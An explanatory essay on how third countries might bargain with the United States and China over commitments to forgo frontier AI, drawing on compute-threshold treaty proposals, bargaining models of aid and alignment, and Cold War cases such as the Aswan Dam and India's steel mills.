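# How third states bargain between the United States and China over AI restraint

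## What third states would be asked to give up

Third-state bargaining over AI restraint is the negotiation that would follow if the United States and China asked other countries to forgo the most advanced artificial intelligence. A third state is any country other than those two, whether a rich middle power or a poor developing country. It could offer alignment, which means siding with one power in diplomacy, security or technology. (AI researchers use the same word for the match between an AI system's aims and those of people.) It could also offer restraint, a commitment not to build the most advanced AI and not to host or supply others who do. Washington and Beijing compete for alignment because a country that sides exclusively with one of them is unavailable to the other. They need not compete for restraint. Both may want it, and both benefit from it whichever of them gives the third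 state something in return, so each may hope that the other will do so.

As of December 2026, no agreement calls for AI restraint by third states. Researchers have drafted treaties, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks. Almost all the evidence on how smaller countries bargain with rival powers comes from cases in which they traded political alignment for benefits, so it may not apply to bargaining over AI restraint.

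### Frontier AI and computing power

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, together with the computing power needed to train them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, step by step to fit large amounts of data. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. More operations tend to produce a more capable model, which can carry more risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them regulate models by this count. It cites a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Excludability is the important property for third states, because the supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated that a few governments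 can keep a country from buying them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. Sixteen H100 chips from the American company Nvidia cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a thousand cost about $31 million, excluding the building and electricity. A frontier data centre can draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

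Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why anyone would approach third states. A halt might last for decades, and a developer elsewhere could catch up long before it ended.

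International law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely example would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake the countries inside it. If so, a single successful outsider could release the United States and China from their promises to each other. Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

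### Degrees of restraint

The mildest form of restraint is control over who gets powerful models and chips. A government would screen the customers of its data centres and refuse some of them. Something close to this already exists, though only the United States wants it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A third state that turns away Chinese customers limits China's access to frontier AI without restraining American development, so in bargaining terms it is mostly aligning with the United States. Such controls also do little about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing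 permission.

A limit on chip clusters goes further, because it binds a country's own developers as well as their foreign customers. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, sixteen of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in a week, but would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. A university department could stay under the limit, but a national AI programme could not.

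Proposals to ban training above a threshold differ widely in where they set it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulation at 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Another draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, would use several thresholds, with stricter consequences at each.

| Training computation (FLOP) | What the figure marks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Start of regulation in Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Scholefield and colleagues |
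| 10²² | Start of compulsory approval and monitoring in the 2025 draft agreement | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²³ | Level above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, in Bilge's treaty | Scholefield and colleagues |
| 10²⁴ | Start of the ban in the 2025 draft agreement | Scher and colleagues |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model of 2025 | Scher and colleagues |
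| 10²⁵ | "Systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act | Scholefield and colleagues |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Start of the outright ban in Bilge's treaty | Scholefield and colleagues |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting duty under the Biden administration's order on AI | Scholefield and colleagues |

A third state that accepted a ban at 10²⁴ would promise not to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which its citizens could already download in 2025. Few third states could train a frontier model today, but many more could manage a run of that size, so a low threshold would restrict countries that a high one would hardly affect.

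The strongest form of restraint is a ban on some research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run could match one 27 times its size from the start, and the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single chip to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware fail unless research on more capable general models stops too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Not all of them live near large data centres, so a ban would also affect universities in countries with few or no AI chips.

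### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building it would probably lead to human extinction, and argue that even a 10% chance of that would justify a halt. Their draft combines all the restrictions above.

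The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The drafters want to keep the number of parties needed for an amendment small, so that the rules can change quickly. Most third states would therefore be accepting limits that others could tighten. The halt would end when conditions were "no longer catastrophically dangerous". The draft suggests some tests for that, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, but a country without a seat on the council would have little influence over the decision.

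A member would also accept considerable intrusion. Its larger stocks of AI chips would go into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Intelligence services and police forces across the coalition would look for undeclared chips, using evidence such as supply-chain records and power consumption. Each government would enforce the research ban at home, and other members would check its compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and spying.

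The paper gives much less detail about what third states would receive in return. Its body mentions "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" as benefits that could encourage countries to join. Members could continue using today's AI, and the draft makes explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. It does not quantify the benefits or divide their cost between Washington and Beijing. The draft is more specific about penalties, listing economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. Members could escalate to other means of disrupting the work if a country continued to pursue superintelligence.

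The export controls affect what the offer is worth. Many countries can buy AI chips today. If the coalition closed that market to non-members and then offered members supervised chips, part of the inducement would be access that buyers used to have.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones. They cite the two powers' influence and lead in AI, and they hope that governments will sign once they understand the danger. Much depends on whether that hope is right. Finke similarly argues that states accepted international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have found expensive or intrusive, because they believed strongly in the risk of nuclear war. A government as frightened of superintelligence as MIRI's researchers are would need no compensation, but one that sees AI mainly as a route to economic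 growth would want compensation for perhaps decades of lost benefits. The draft's own list of drawbacks includes the loss of beneficial capabilities. How much compensation a government would want therefore depends on what it believes about the risk, which it could easily understate because the two powers would find it hard to observe.

Other proposals would give third states a stake instead of a payment. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have also proposed an international joint laboratory. A country that joined one of these schemes would give up its own frontier programme and presumably receive a share in a common one, but the size of that share and control over the results would have to be negotiated. Scholefield and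 colleagues propose a less demanding treaty, which would let development above a threshold continue under compulsory audits. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments are a long way from any of this. They agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a Beijing summit in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A first session took place in September, when Beijing was also courting other countries with open-source AI, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

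Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week made the talks more regular. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration prefers this name for AI) and a channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. China's state news agency confirmed both in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

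The two governments publicly disagree about rules for the rest of the world. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", in the words of Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). When Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

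The Shenzhen meeting yielded one result, at least by the American account. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's appeal for coordination on AI safety and for human control, but no such military pledge. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

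None of these steps limits training in either country or asks a third state to forgo frontier AI. Before making such a request, the two powers would have to want restraint themselves, and then want it from others enough to pay or threaten them. Third states would then have some experience of dealing with rival powers to draw on, but nobody has yet tried to put a price on this kind of restraint. Could they use the rivalry to get more in return for restraint, or could they refuse it altogether and get the technology anyway?

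## What it means to play two rivals against each other

A third state plays two powers off against each other when it deals with one partly to get better terms from the other. It can use the first power's offer, or the threat to accept it, as leverage even if it has no intention of switching sides. The offer need not be formal, and a visit from one power's foreign minister may be enough to worry the other.

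### Hedging and its neighbours

Most research on small states caught between large ones concerns hedging, or keeping ties with both powers to limit the harm if either turns hostile or unreliable. The political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee compares it to insurance in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*. A hedging government signals that it isn't taking sides, spreads its economic and military ties widely, and adopts measures that offset one another, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another. It gives up some of the benefits of full commitment in exchange for a fallback.

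Evelyn Goh's older definition of hedging is also widely used. Under it, states hedge when they cannot settle on a simpler strategy and instead "cultivate a middle position" to avoid choosing one power at the obvious expense of the other. The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* narrows this to behaviour that leaves a state's loyalties ambiguous. By that definition a treaty ally cannot really hedge, so Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore qualify while Thailand and the Philippines do not. Kuik, however, counts Thailand as a hedger. Some of the disagreement over which states hedge comes from the meaning of the term, which Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) call "deeply contested".

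One way to tell hedging from playing off is to ask what the state would do if one power made a much better offer. A hedger would keep its ties with the other power as insurance. A state playing the two off would give up those ties if the offer were good enough, or keep them only to bargain again later. Playing off also needs more publicity than hedging, because a state seeking a better offer needs the power it is bargaining with to know that the other is interested. Kuik observes that hardly any government describes its own policy as hedging, partly because the word implies distrust and could provoke the dangers the policy is meant to reduce.

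Many governments probably do both. Ties that a state keeps as insurance also give it an alternative partner, which is useful in any negotiation.

| Behaviour | What the state does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Playing off | Uses one power's interest as leverage over the other | Better terms |
| Hedging | Keeps offsetting ties with both | Insurance |
| Non-alignment | Declines to join either side | Independence, as a principle |
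| Bandwagoning | Sides with the stronger or rising power | Profit or safety |
| Balancing | Arms or allies itself against the strongest or most threatening power | Security |

Non-alignment is the easiest of these to confuse with hedging. According to *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020), both involve not taking sides, but only a hedger actively pursues measures that counteract each other. A non-aligned government could stay out of both camps on principle and ask for nothing in return. Official labels do little to distinguish the two, because Kuik finds that hedging governments like to call themselves "non-aligned", "neutral" or "independent".

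### A hard case: South Africa and Russia

In 2022 South Africa abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It later hosted the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and took part in military exercises with Russia, while continuing to cooperate with Western governments.

Luongo (2024), in *Playing Hard to Get*, interprets this as an attempt to get more from the United States. He doubts that South Africa saw Russia as a long-term partner, because Russia's economy was precarious and its aid budget tiny. American officials soon arranged several high-profile visits, which he takes as early evidence that the tactic was working. But a hedger could have done the same things. Luongo thinks that oil and arms probably played a role, and a government that wanted to protect its access to either had reason not to offend Moscow. The visits show that Washington was worried,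 but not that South Africa had planned to worry it or got anything of value. To tell whether South Africa was hedging or bargaining, we would need to know what its officials asked for in private, and whether they would have cooled towards Russia once they got it.

Uganda looks more like a case of playing rivals off against each other. It held a seat on the UN Security Council when the major powers wanted new sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Three weeks before the vote, it received Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, to discuss the issue. It then voted for the sanctions and won concessions on its own security concerns, apparently in exchange. Even here, Luongo only infers the motive, reasoning that Uganda was unlikely to care about protecting Iran's nuclear programme.

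Luongo explains such behaviour with a model that has only one buyer, a donor that wants a policy adopted but cannot tell which governments already favour it. Suppose a government that truly opposes the policy would adopt it only for a payment of at least 3, while a friendly government would adopt it for nothing. A friendly government that pretends to be opposed can then collect 3. If the pretence does it harm worth 1 at home, it still gains 2 overall. When that harm is small enough and the donor cares enough about the policy, some friendly governments lie, and the donor pays them at least some of the time.

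Luongo then examined abstentions and absences in the General Assembly, which he regards as low-risk ways to look unfriendly. Poor US allies that abstained or were absent more often tended to receive more aid later from the United States and the international institutions it dominates. The correlation remains after adjusting for other measured differences between countries, but something he did not measure could explain both the voting behavior and the aid. It is at least consistent with the idea that countries can get more aid by seeming hard to win over, a pretence that is easier to believe when they could turn to a rival power.

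### What playing off requires

The strategy works only if both powers want something from the state and compete for it, the state can credibly turn to either, and neither can punish the state without significant losses of its own.

Both powers want things from third states. IMF (2026) describes American pressure on European governments and companies to stop using 5G equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It also describes how China bundles loans with other economic ties, so a borrower that defaults would lose them all at once, and how Beijing might ask for closer geopolitical alignment in exchange. A state's choice can matter more to a power than the state's own market because it can influence other states. A telecommunications network becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, so each country that rejects Huawei makes Huawei less attractive to the rest.

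The powers bid against each other only for things they can't both have, such as an exclusive military base or a telecommunications contract.

The threat to switch must also be believable. The Asan Forum describes Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam as constrained by China, mainly because they are so close to it. Few would believe a threat by Laos to turn against Beijing. Such constraints can loosen, as they did when Vietnam after 2009 and Myanmar after 2011 formed outside ties that had not been feasible before. Domestic opinion also matters, because a rival has little reason to offer a government concessions to keep it from joining a power its voters are known to detest.

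Playing two rivals against each other can fail when either rival can punish the third state with little harm to itself. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a great power's influence as the ability to threaten changes in trade and finance. Such threats work best on countries that have no good substitute for the relationship, but they also lead other countries to reduce their dependence on the power. In their model, a dominant power can therefore gain by committing to limit coercion, which keeps countries in its network. A third state benefits from that commitment only while the power honours it. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, concludes that even hedging ultimately harmed some states. Open bargaining with two rivals seems more likely to provoke them than quiet hedging.

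### A worked example of the price

Suppose the United States values a state's exclusive alignment at 10 and China values it at 7. The units could be billions of dollars a year. Siding with either power costs the state 1, perhaps in lost trade or trouble at home.

If the United States is the only buyer, it needs to pay about 1. A state that turns the offer down sides with nobody and receives nothing (its outside option), so any payment slightly above its cost is worth taking. If China also bids, it can offer as much as 7, which would leave the state 6 better off. The United States has to match that, so it pays about 7 and still gains 3, while China pays nothing.

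The price therefore depends on how much the losing bidder would pay. If the United States valued the alignment at 100, it would still pay about 7. If China valued it at 9.5, the price would rise to about 9.5 and the state would capture nearly all the benefit. A close contest helps a third state most, and one power's eagerness does little for it if the other is indifferent.

The United States can pay less if it can threaten the state. Suppose it can inflict a loss of 4 on the state for choosing China. China's best offer is then worth 2 to the state (7 − 1 − 4), and the United States can match it by paying 3. That is 4 less than it would pay without the threat, which it never has to carry out. If it could inflict a loss of 6, China's offer would be worth nothing and the price would fall back to about 1.

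China might be able to make the same threat. If it could also inflict a loss of 4 on the state for choosing the United States, the price would return to 7, because the United States would have to compensate the state for that loss. The state would be no better off, because it would receive 7, bear its cost of 1 and lose 4 to China, leaving it with 2.

| Situation | US payment | State's net gain |
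|---|---|---|
| United States is the only buyer | about 1 | about 0 |
| China also bids, up to 7 | about 7 | about 6 |
| China bids up to 9.5 | about 9.5 | about 8.5 |
| China bids up to 7; US can inflict 4 | about 3 | about 2 |
| China bids up to 7; each can inflict 4 | about 7 | about 2 |

The state's own sympathies also affect how much the United States must offer. If its voters disliked China so much that it would lose 3 instead of 1 by siding with Beijing, China's offer would be worth 4 to it and the United States could win with 5. A state that prefers the Americans therefore has a reason to hide it, the incentive that Luongo studied.

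The example assumes that each party knows how much the state's alignment is worth to the others. A real government has to guess how much China would offer, and if it guesses too high, it may turn down the best American offer it will ever get. The example also assumes that the state sells its alignment whole, to one buyer. Most states side with one power on some questions and with the other on the rest, and many have taken money from both.

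### Meyer and Wesseler's model

*Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) models alignment as a matter of degree, with both powers paying countries to move closer to them. Meyer and Wesseler built the model for the Cold War and later applied it to the United States and China. In the Cold War version, the two superpowers simultaneously announce payments and threats, and each country then chooses a position between 0, full alignment with the Soviet Union, and 1, full alignment with the United States.

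Every country starts with a preferred position, the one it would take if no outsider tried to influence it. Moving away from this position leaves the country worse off, and the loss grows steeply near the ends of the scale. Meyer and Wesseler measure this loss by the change in log-odds, the logarithm of a/(1 − a), where a is the country's alignment. The loss is about 0.4 for a move from 0.5 to 0.6, but about 2.5 for a move of the same length from 0.89 to 0.99. It would be infinite at 0 or 1, so neither superpower can offer a country enough to win its full alignment. This fits the historical record in one respect, as no country outside the Soviet bloc voted with either superpower on every UN resolution in any year.

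Meyer and Wesseler model how payments shift a country's preferred position with a contest formula taken from research on lobbying and armed conflict. Each side's spending pulls the country towards it, with diminishing returns, and the result depends on how the two pulls compare. The parameter β measures how effective the money is. If β were 0.5 for both sides, a neutral country that received four times as much from Washington as from Moscow would move from an alignment of 0.5 to 0.67. At 0.05, the top of the range they estimate from Cold War data, it would move only to 0.52.

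Each superpower sets a limit and threatens trade sanctions against any country that crosses it. Its power over a country is the loss those sanctions would cause. In 1968, for example, a left-wing coup in Peru brought in a government that sought to expropriate an American-owned oil company. The United States threatened to suspend the sugar trade, and the two sides reached a compromise.

A second superpower limits this kind of extortion even if it offers the country nothing. Suppose the United States can inflict a loss of 0.5 on a neutral country, in the model's units. Without a rival, it could push the country's position to 0.62. If the Soviet Union can inflict a loss of 0.3 on the country for moving toward the United States, the United States can push it only to 0.55. Equal threats cancel out, and the country stays at its preferred position.

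Putting these pieces together gives the country's final alignment:

log(a / (1 − a)) = log(π / (1 − π)) + β₁ log c₁ − β₂ log c₂ + P₁ − P₂

Here π is the preferred position, c is a superpower's payment and P is its power over the country. The subscript 1 stands for the United States and 2 for the Soviet Union.

It remains to work out how much each superpower will pay. The United States gains v₁ × a, where v₁ is the value it places on moving the country all the way from 0 to 1, and loses whatever it spends. It should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of alignment. That point is reached when

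c₁ = β₁ × v₁ × a(1 − a)

and the same holds for the Soviet Union, with its own β and v. The term a(1 − a) is largest when a is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at either end. Payments therefore peak where the superpowers' hold on a country is roughly balanced. A dollar spent on a firmly committed country hardly moves it, much as an advertisement in a safe seat wins few elections. The weaker side gives up there, and the stronger side then has little reason to be generous.

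The following figures illustrate the pattern for a country whose preferred position is 0.5. Both superpowers value it at 1,000, and β is 0.05 for each.

| US lead in power (P₁ − P₂) | Country's alignment | Payment by each superpower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.3 |

In the balanced case the country collects 25 in total and does not move, because the two payments cancel out. Neither superpower can gain by stopping its payments, since the country would then move towards the other. The country's own preferences also count towards the balance. A country that leans towards Washington will attract the most money if Moscow has a somewhat stronger economic hold over it.

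### Why both powers pay, and what the model leaves out

In the earlier price example, only the winner paid. Standard models in which donors can withdraw an offer if the recipient disappoints them give the same result. Meyer and Wesseler reject that result because many non-aligned countries received aid from both superpowers. In the main version of their model, each superpower spends its money whatever the country then does. They also tried a version in which a superpower pays only for decisions that go its way. Both superpowers still pay, because the country makes many decisions, such as UN votes, and sides with each of them on some. Across 10,000 simulated combinations of the other parameters, with β fixed at 0.05, the two versions gave almost identical results. The prediction does not seem to depend much on whether donors can enforce their conditions, at least when money influences decisions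 as weakly as the Cold War data suggest.

In this model, the country picks a position after both superpowers have moved. It does not bargain, bluff, or carry one side's offer to the other. Rivalry alone can therefore lead both superpowers to pay the same country. A country that received aid from both sides need not have played them against each other, and its leaders may deserve less credit for cunning than they claimed.

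The model's most important assumption is that the superpowers are buying alignment. The American gain grows with a and the Soviet gain with 1 − a, so a state can move towards one only by moving away from the other. The model therefore does not cover restraint on AI, which both the United States and China might want.

Meyer and Wesseler also hold trade dependence fixed, which they regard as reasonable only in the short run, and leave out economic ties between the two superpowers. Omitting those ties matters more for the United States and China, which trade with each other far more than the Cold War rivals did. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models rivals whose trade with each other is valuable. In that model, each rival must consider whether selling to the other will strengthen the other's hold over other countries.

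Meyer and Wesseler infer a country's alignment from its UN votes. If Luongo is right that some friendly governments abstain to make their support look expensive, those votes understate how closely they are aligned with their donors.

### Leaders and their supporters

So far the state has been a single actor with one set of preferences, but in practice a leader makes the deal, and the leader wants to stay in office. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) starts from this point and models aid as payment for a policy concession that people in the recipient country dislike. The leader can make the concession without losing office only by compensating the supporters he depends on.

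The cost of compensating a leader's supporters for a concession depends on how many supporters the leader needs. Suppose a concession is as bad as losing $10 for everyone in the country. A ruler who depends on 1,000 officers and officials can compensate them with $10,000 in jobs, contracts or cash, while a prime minister who depends on five million voters would need $50 million. Leaders with large coalitions rely mostly on public goods, such as good schools or popular policies, which are poorly suited to compensating people for an unpopular concession. Leaders with small coalitions therefore sell concessions for less.

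Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2009 study tested the theory on aid from rich OECD countries between 1960 and 2001. Poor countries whose leaders depended on small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, the amount rose with the size of the leader's coalition, the country's wealth and the importance of the policy. Both results fit the theory that donors prefer leaders who will make concessions for little aid, and give more when they need a concession from a leader who requires more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007) found support for a similar model in American aid data since the Second World War. These tests show who received aid and how much, but give only indirect evidence of the concessions. Poverty might also attract aid for other reasons, although the 2009 study found little sign of humanitarian motives.

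When donors compete, a leader's payment depends less on the minimum the leader would accept. In the worked example, a lone buyer would pay about 0.2 to a leader who needed at least 0.2 to side with either power, and about 5 to one who needed at least 5. With China bidding up to 7, both would get about 7. Competition thus raises the first leader's gain over the minimum from almost nothing to 6.8, but the second leader's only to 2. Rulers with small coalitions will accept less, so they have the most to gain from a second bidder.

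A government can successfully play two powers off against each other and still leave most of its people worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that aid-for-policy deals benefit the leaders on both sides and harm the recipient country's population, which lives with the policy concession while the ruler's supporters receive much of the money.

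## What non-aligned states obtained from both Cold War superpowers

During the Cold War, many governments took money from Washington and Moscow at the same time. Meyer and Wesseler count 113 countries outside the two blocs that received aid from at least one superpower between 1955 and 1985, including 72 that received it from both. The United States committed $426 billion to non-aligned countries over those years and the Soviet Union $337 billion, in 2011 dollars. In a typical year, the average recipient got about 1.5% of its GDP from the United States and 1% from the Soviet Union, together more than a tenth of its government's budget. The median recipient got about half as much, and the largest recipients got more than 7% of GDP.

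These totals do not show whether anybody bargained for the money, since rivalry alone could have led both superpowers to pay. Records of negotiations are more informative, and Egypt and India have left some of the best.

### Egypt and the Aswan Dam

Gamal Abdel Nasser's government wanted to build a high dam on the Nile at Aswan that would expand Egypt's farmland by about a third and generate power for industry. The dam would cost about $1.1 billion, and Egypt would need roughly $500 million in foreign currency. The World Bank hesitated for years. Nasser was already buying Soviet-bloc arms, and in 1955 the Soviets offered to lend him $300 million over 30 years at 2% interest, according to Time's *Egypt*. The US embassy in Cairo had warned that Egyptians were wary of such offers but might find them "more interesting" if Western finance failed, as it recalled in *Telegram From the Embassy in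 Egypt to the Department of State*. Washington's serious interest in the dam began with the Soviet offer, according to a second Time report, also headed *Egypt*.

In December 1955 the US under secretary of state, Herbert Hoover Jr, argued that the West had to finance Egypt's Aswan Dam to keep Soviet influence out. The plan in his *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)* combined a World Bank loan of $200 million with American and British grants of another $200 million over ten years, so about half the money would be a gift. In return, Egypt had to agree with Sudan on how to divide the Nile's waters, follow "sound fiscal and monetary policies" and take on no foreign debt that might impair its repayments to the Bank. That last condition would probably have limited Egypt's purchases of Soviet-bloc arms on credit. The American and British governments then offered nearly $70 million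 to start the work, according to HISTORY.com's *United States withdraws offer of aid for Aswan Dam* (2009). In an oral history published by ADST, an American diplomat remembered the US share as about $56 million.

Until then, Soviet competition had helped Egypt much as bargaining theory predicts. Nasser then held out for more, answering the Western offer with counterproposals. In June 1956 the Soviet foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, visited Cairo, and Washington received contradictory reports of what he had offered. Some described an interest-free $400 million loan, repayable in cotton over sixty years. According to a British report, he had offered nothing firm. George Allen, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, speculated in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* that Nasser had no Soviet offer and knew that his bargaining position would be "severely deflated"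 if he travelled to Moscow without a Western commitment.

On 13 July the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told President Eisenhower that the United States had "sat tight" during Shepilov's visit and that the Egyptians were now ready to accept the original terms (State Department Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Six days later the United States withdrew the offer, and Britain soon did the same (Sorby 2016).

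Dulles had several reasons to back out besides any belief that Egypt was bluffing. In his memorandum, Allen mentioned opposition in Congress, a lack of grant funds that year, Egypt's heavy spending on Soviet-bloc arms, and objections from other countries on the Nile. He also predicted a "serious reaction" from Iraq, Turkey and Iran, which were friendly to the West. If a power pays a non-aligned country generously, its own allies may wonder what they get for their loyalty. Dulles later also cited Egypt's worsening finances, its hostile broadcasts and its recognition of communist China, according to the State Department's record of a conversation at the Waldorf Astoria on 9 October 1956.

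Allen had recommended a softer course, in which Dulles would privately tell Egypt that the United States could not proceed for now but might help later if Egypt cooperated. Someone wrote "Not approved" at the end of the memorandum. *From development aid to geopolitical leverage* (Third World Centre for Water Management, 2026) reports that scholars have since described the withdrawal as an attempt to enforce alignment through development aid.

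If so, it failed. On 26 July Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company and said its revenues could pay for the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt that autumn, then withdrew under pressure from both superpowers.

Soviet finance for the dam came only in December 1958. The contract, published by the University of Exeter as *An Egyptian-Soviet Agreement about the Aswan Dam Construction (1959)*, provided up to 400 million roubles for the first stage, repayable in twelve equal annual instalments at 2.5% interest. A NATO (1959) paper put the credit at $100 million, about a quarter of the foreign currency the project needed. Early in 1960 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to join the second stage on the same terms, as Time reported at the ground-breaking. CIA (1972) lists that second credit at $216 million.

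Egypt had therefore waited two and a half years and borrowed $316 million, whereas the West had planned to give it $200 million and lend it another $200 million. The Soviet loans also had harsher terms than the offer reported in 1955. In equal annual payments, repaying $100 million would take about $4.5 million a year on the reported terms (30 years at 2%), but $9.7 million on the actual ones (12 years at 2.5%). Moscow probably applied its usual terms, since it gave India the same ones, though it may have seen no need to be generous once the West had left.

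Egypt was short of foreign currency, and the Soviet contract let it repay in Egyptian pounds, which Soviet organisations could then spend on Egyptian goods. The CIA observed in 1972 that Egypt had paid partly with low-quality manufactured goods that it could not easily have sold elsewhere.

Egypt also continued to receive Western money. Before 1967, Western countries supplied about 70% of the development finance that Egypt received from other governments, and the Soviet Union supplied about a quarter. The United States helped pay to move the ancient temples at Abu Simbel, which the reservoir behind the Soviet-financed dam would have flooded. Nasser lost one negotiation badly, but Egypt continued to benefit from the rivalry for another decade.

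### Steel mills for India

India had more bidders for the publicly owned steel mills that its government wanted as the basis for heavy industry. In August 1953 the government signed an agreement with two West German companies, Krupp and Demag. A minister told parliament that the project, later built at Rourkela, would cost about 712.5 million rupees, of which the Germans would contribute some 95 million as share capital (Rajya Sabha, 1953). In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to build a mill at Bhilai, its first such aid to a country outside the communist bloc. British companies built a third mill at Durgapur.

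The best account of these deals is *The Price of Aid* by the historian David Engerman, who used Indian, Soviet, American and British archives. Brookings' *Aid wars*, a summary of the book, notes that India approached Japan and West Germany before it turned to the Soviets. India's most senior civil servants did not want to use Moscow at all, even as leverage. In Raghavan, Bhagavan and colleagues' *Roundtable Review* of the book (2018), the historian Amit Das Gupta describes a meeting in late 1955 at which they resolved to sign no agreements with the Soviets because they expected political demands in return. The breakthrough with the Soviets came when Khrushchev visited India soon afterwards.

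Bhilai alarmed the Americans into giving India more aid, whether or not India intended this. Khrushchev calculated that Soviet aid had "catalyzed" 70% of the aid India received from the West. He had an obvious interest in a high figure, and the Kennedy administration also gave more because it feared communist China. But he was probably right that the main benefit of Soviet aid to India was the Western response. According to Das Gupta, West Germany alone gave India more aid than the entire Soviet bloc.

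The builders treated the mills as showcases. According to *Forging the Indian Steel Industry* (2024), the Krupp consortium started its blast furnace at Rourkela one day before the Soviets started theirs, although it had no facilities yet for processing the iron. Some 35,000 tons of unprocessed steel piled up, and the consortium had to send it to Germany for processing and bring it back. The converters, which turn iron into steel, broke down after an eighth of their expected life. Soviet engineers at Bhilai used designs from the 1930s, and their work went more or less to plan. Das Gupta nevertheless considers Rourkela the better plant, since Bhilai at first made only railway track. India's steel output doubled from three to six million tons between 1960 and 1964.

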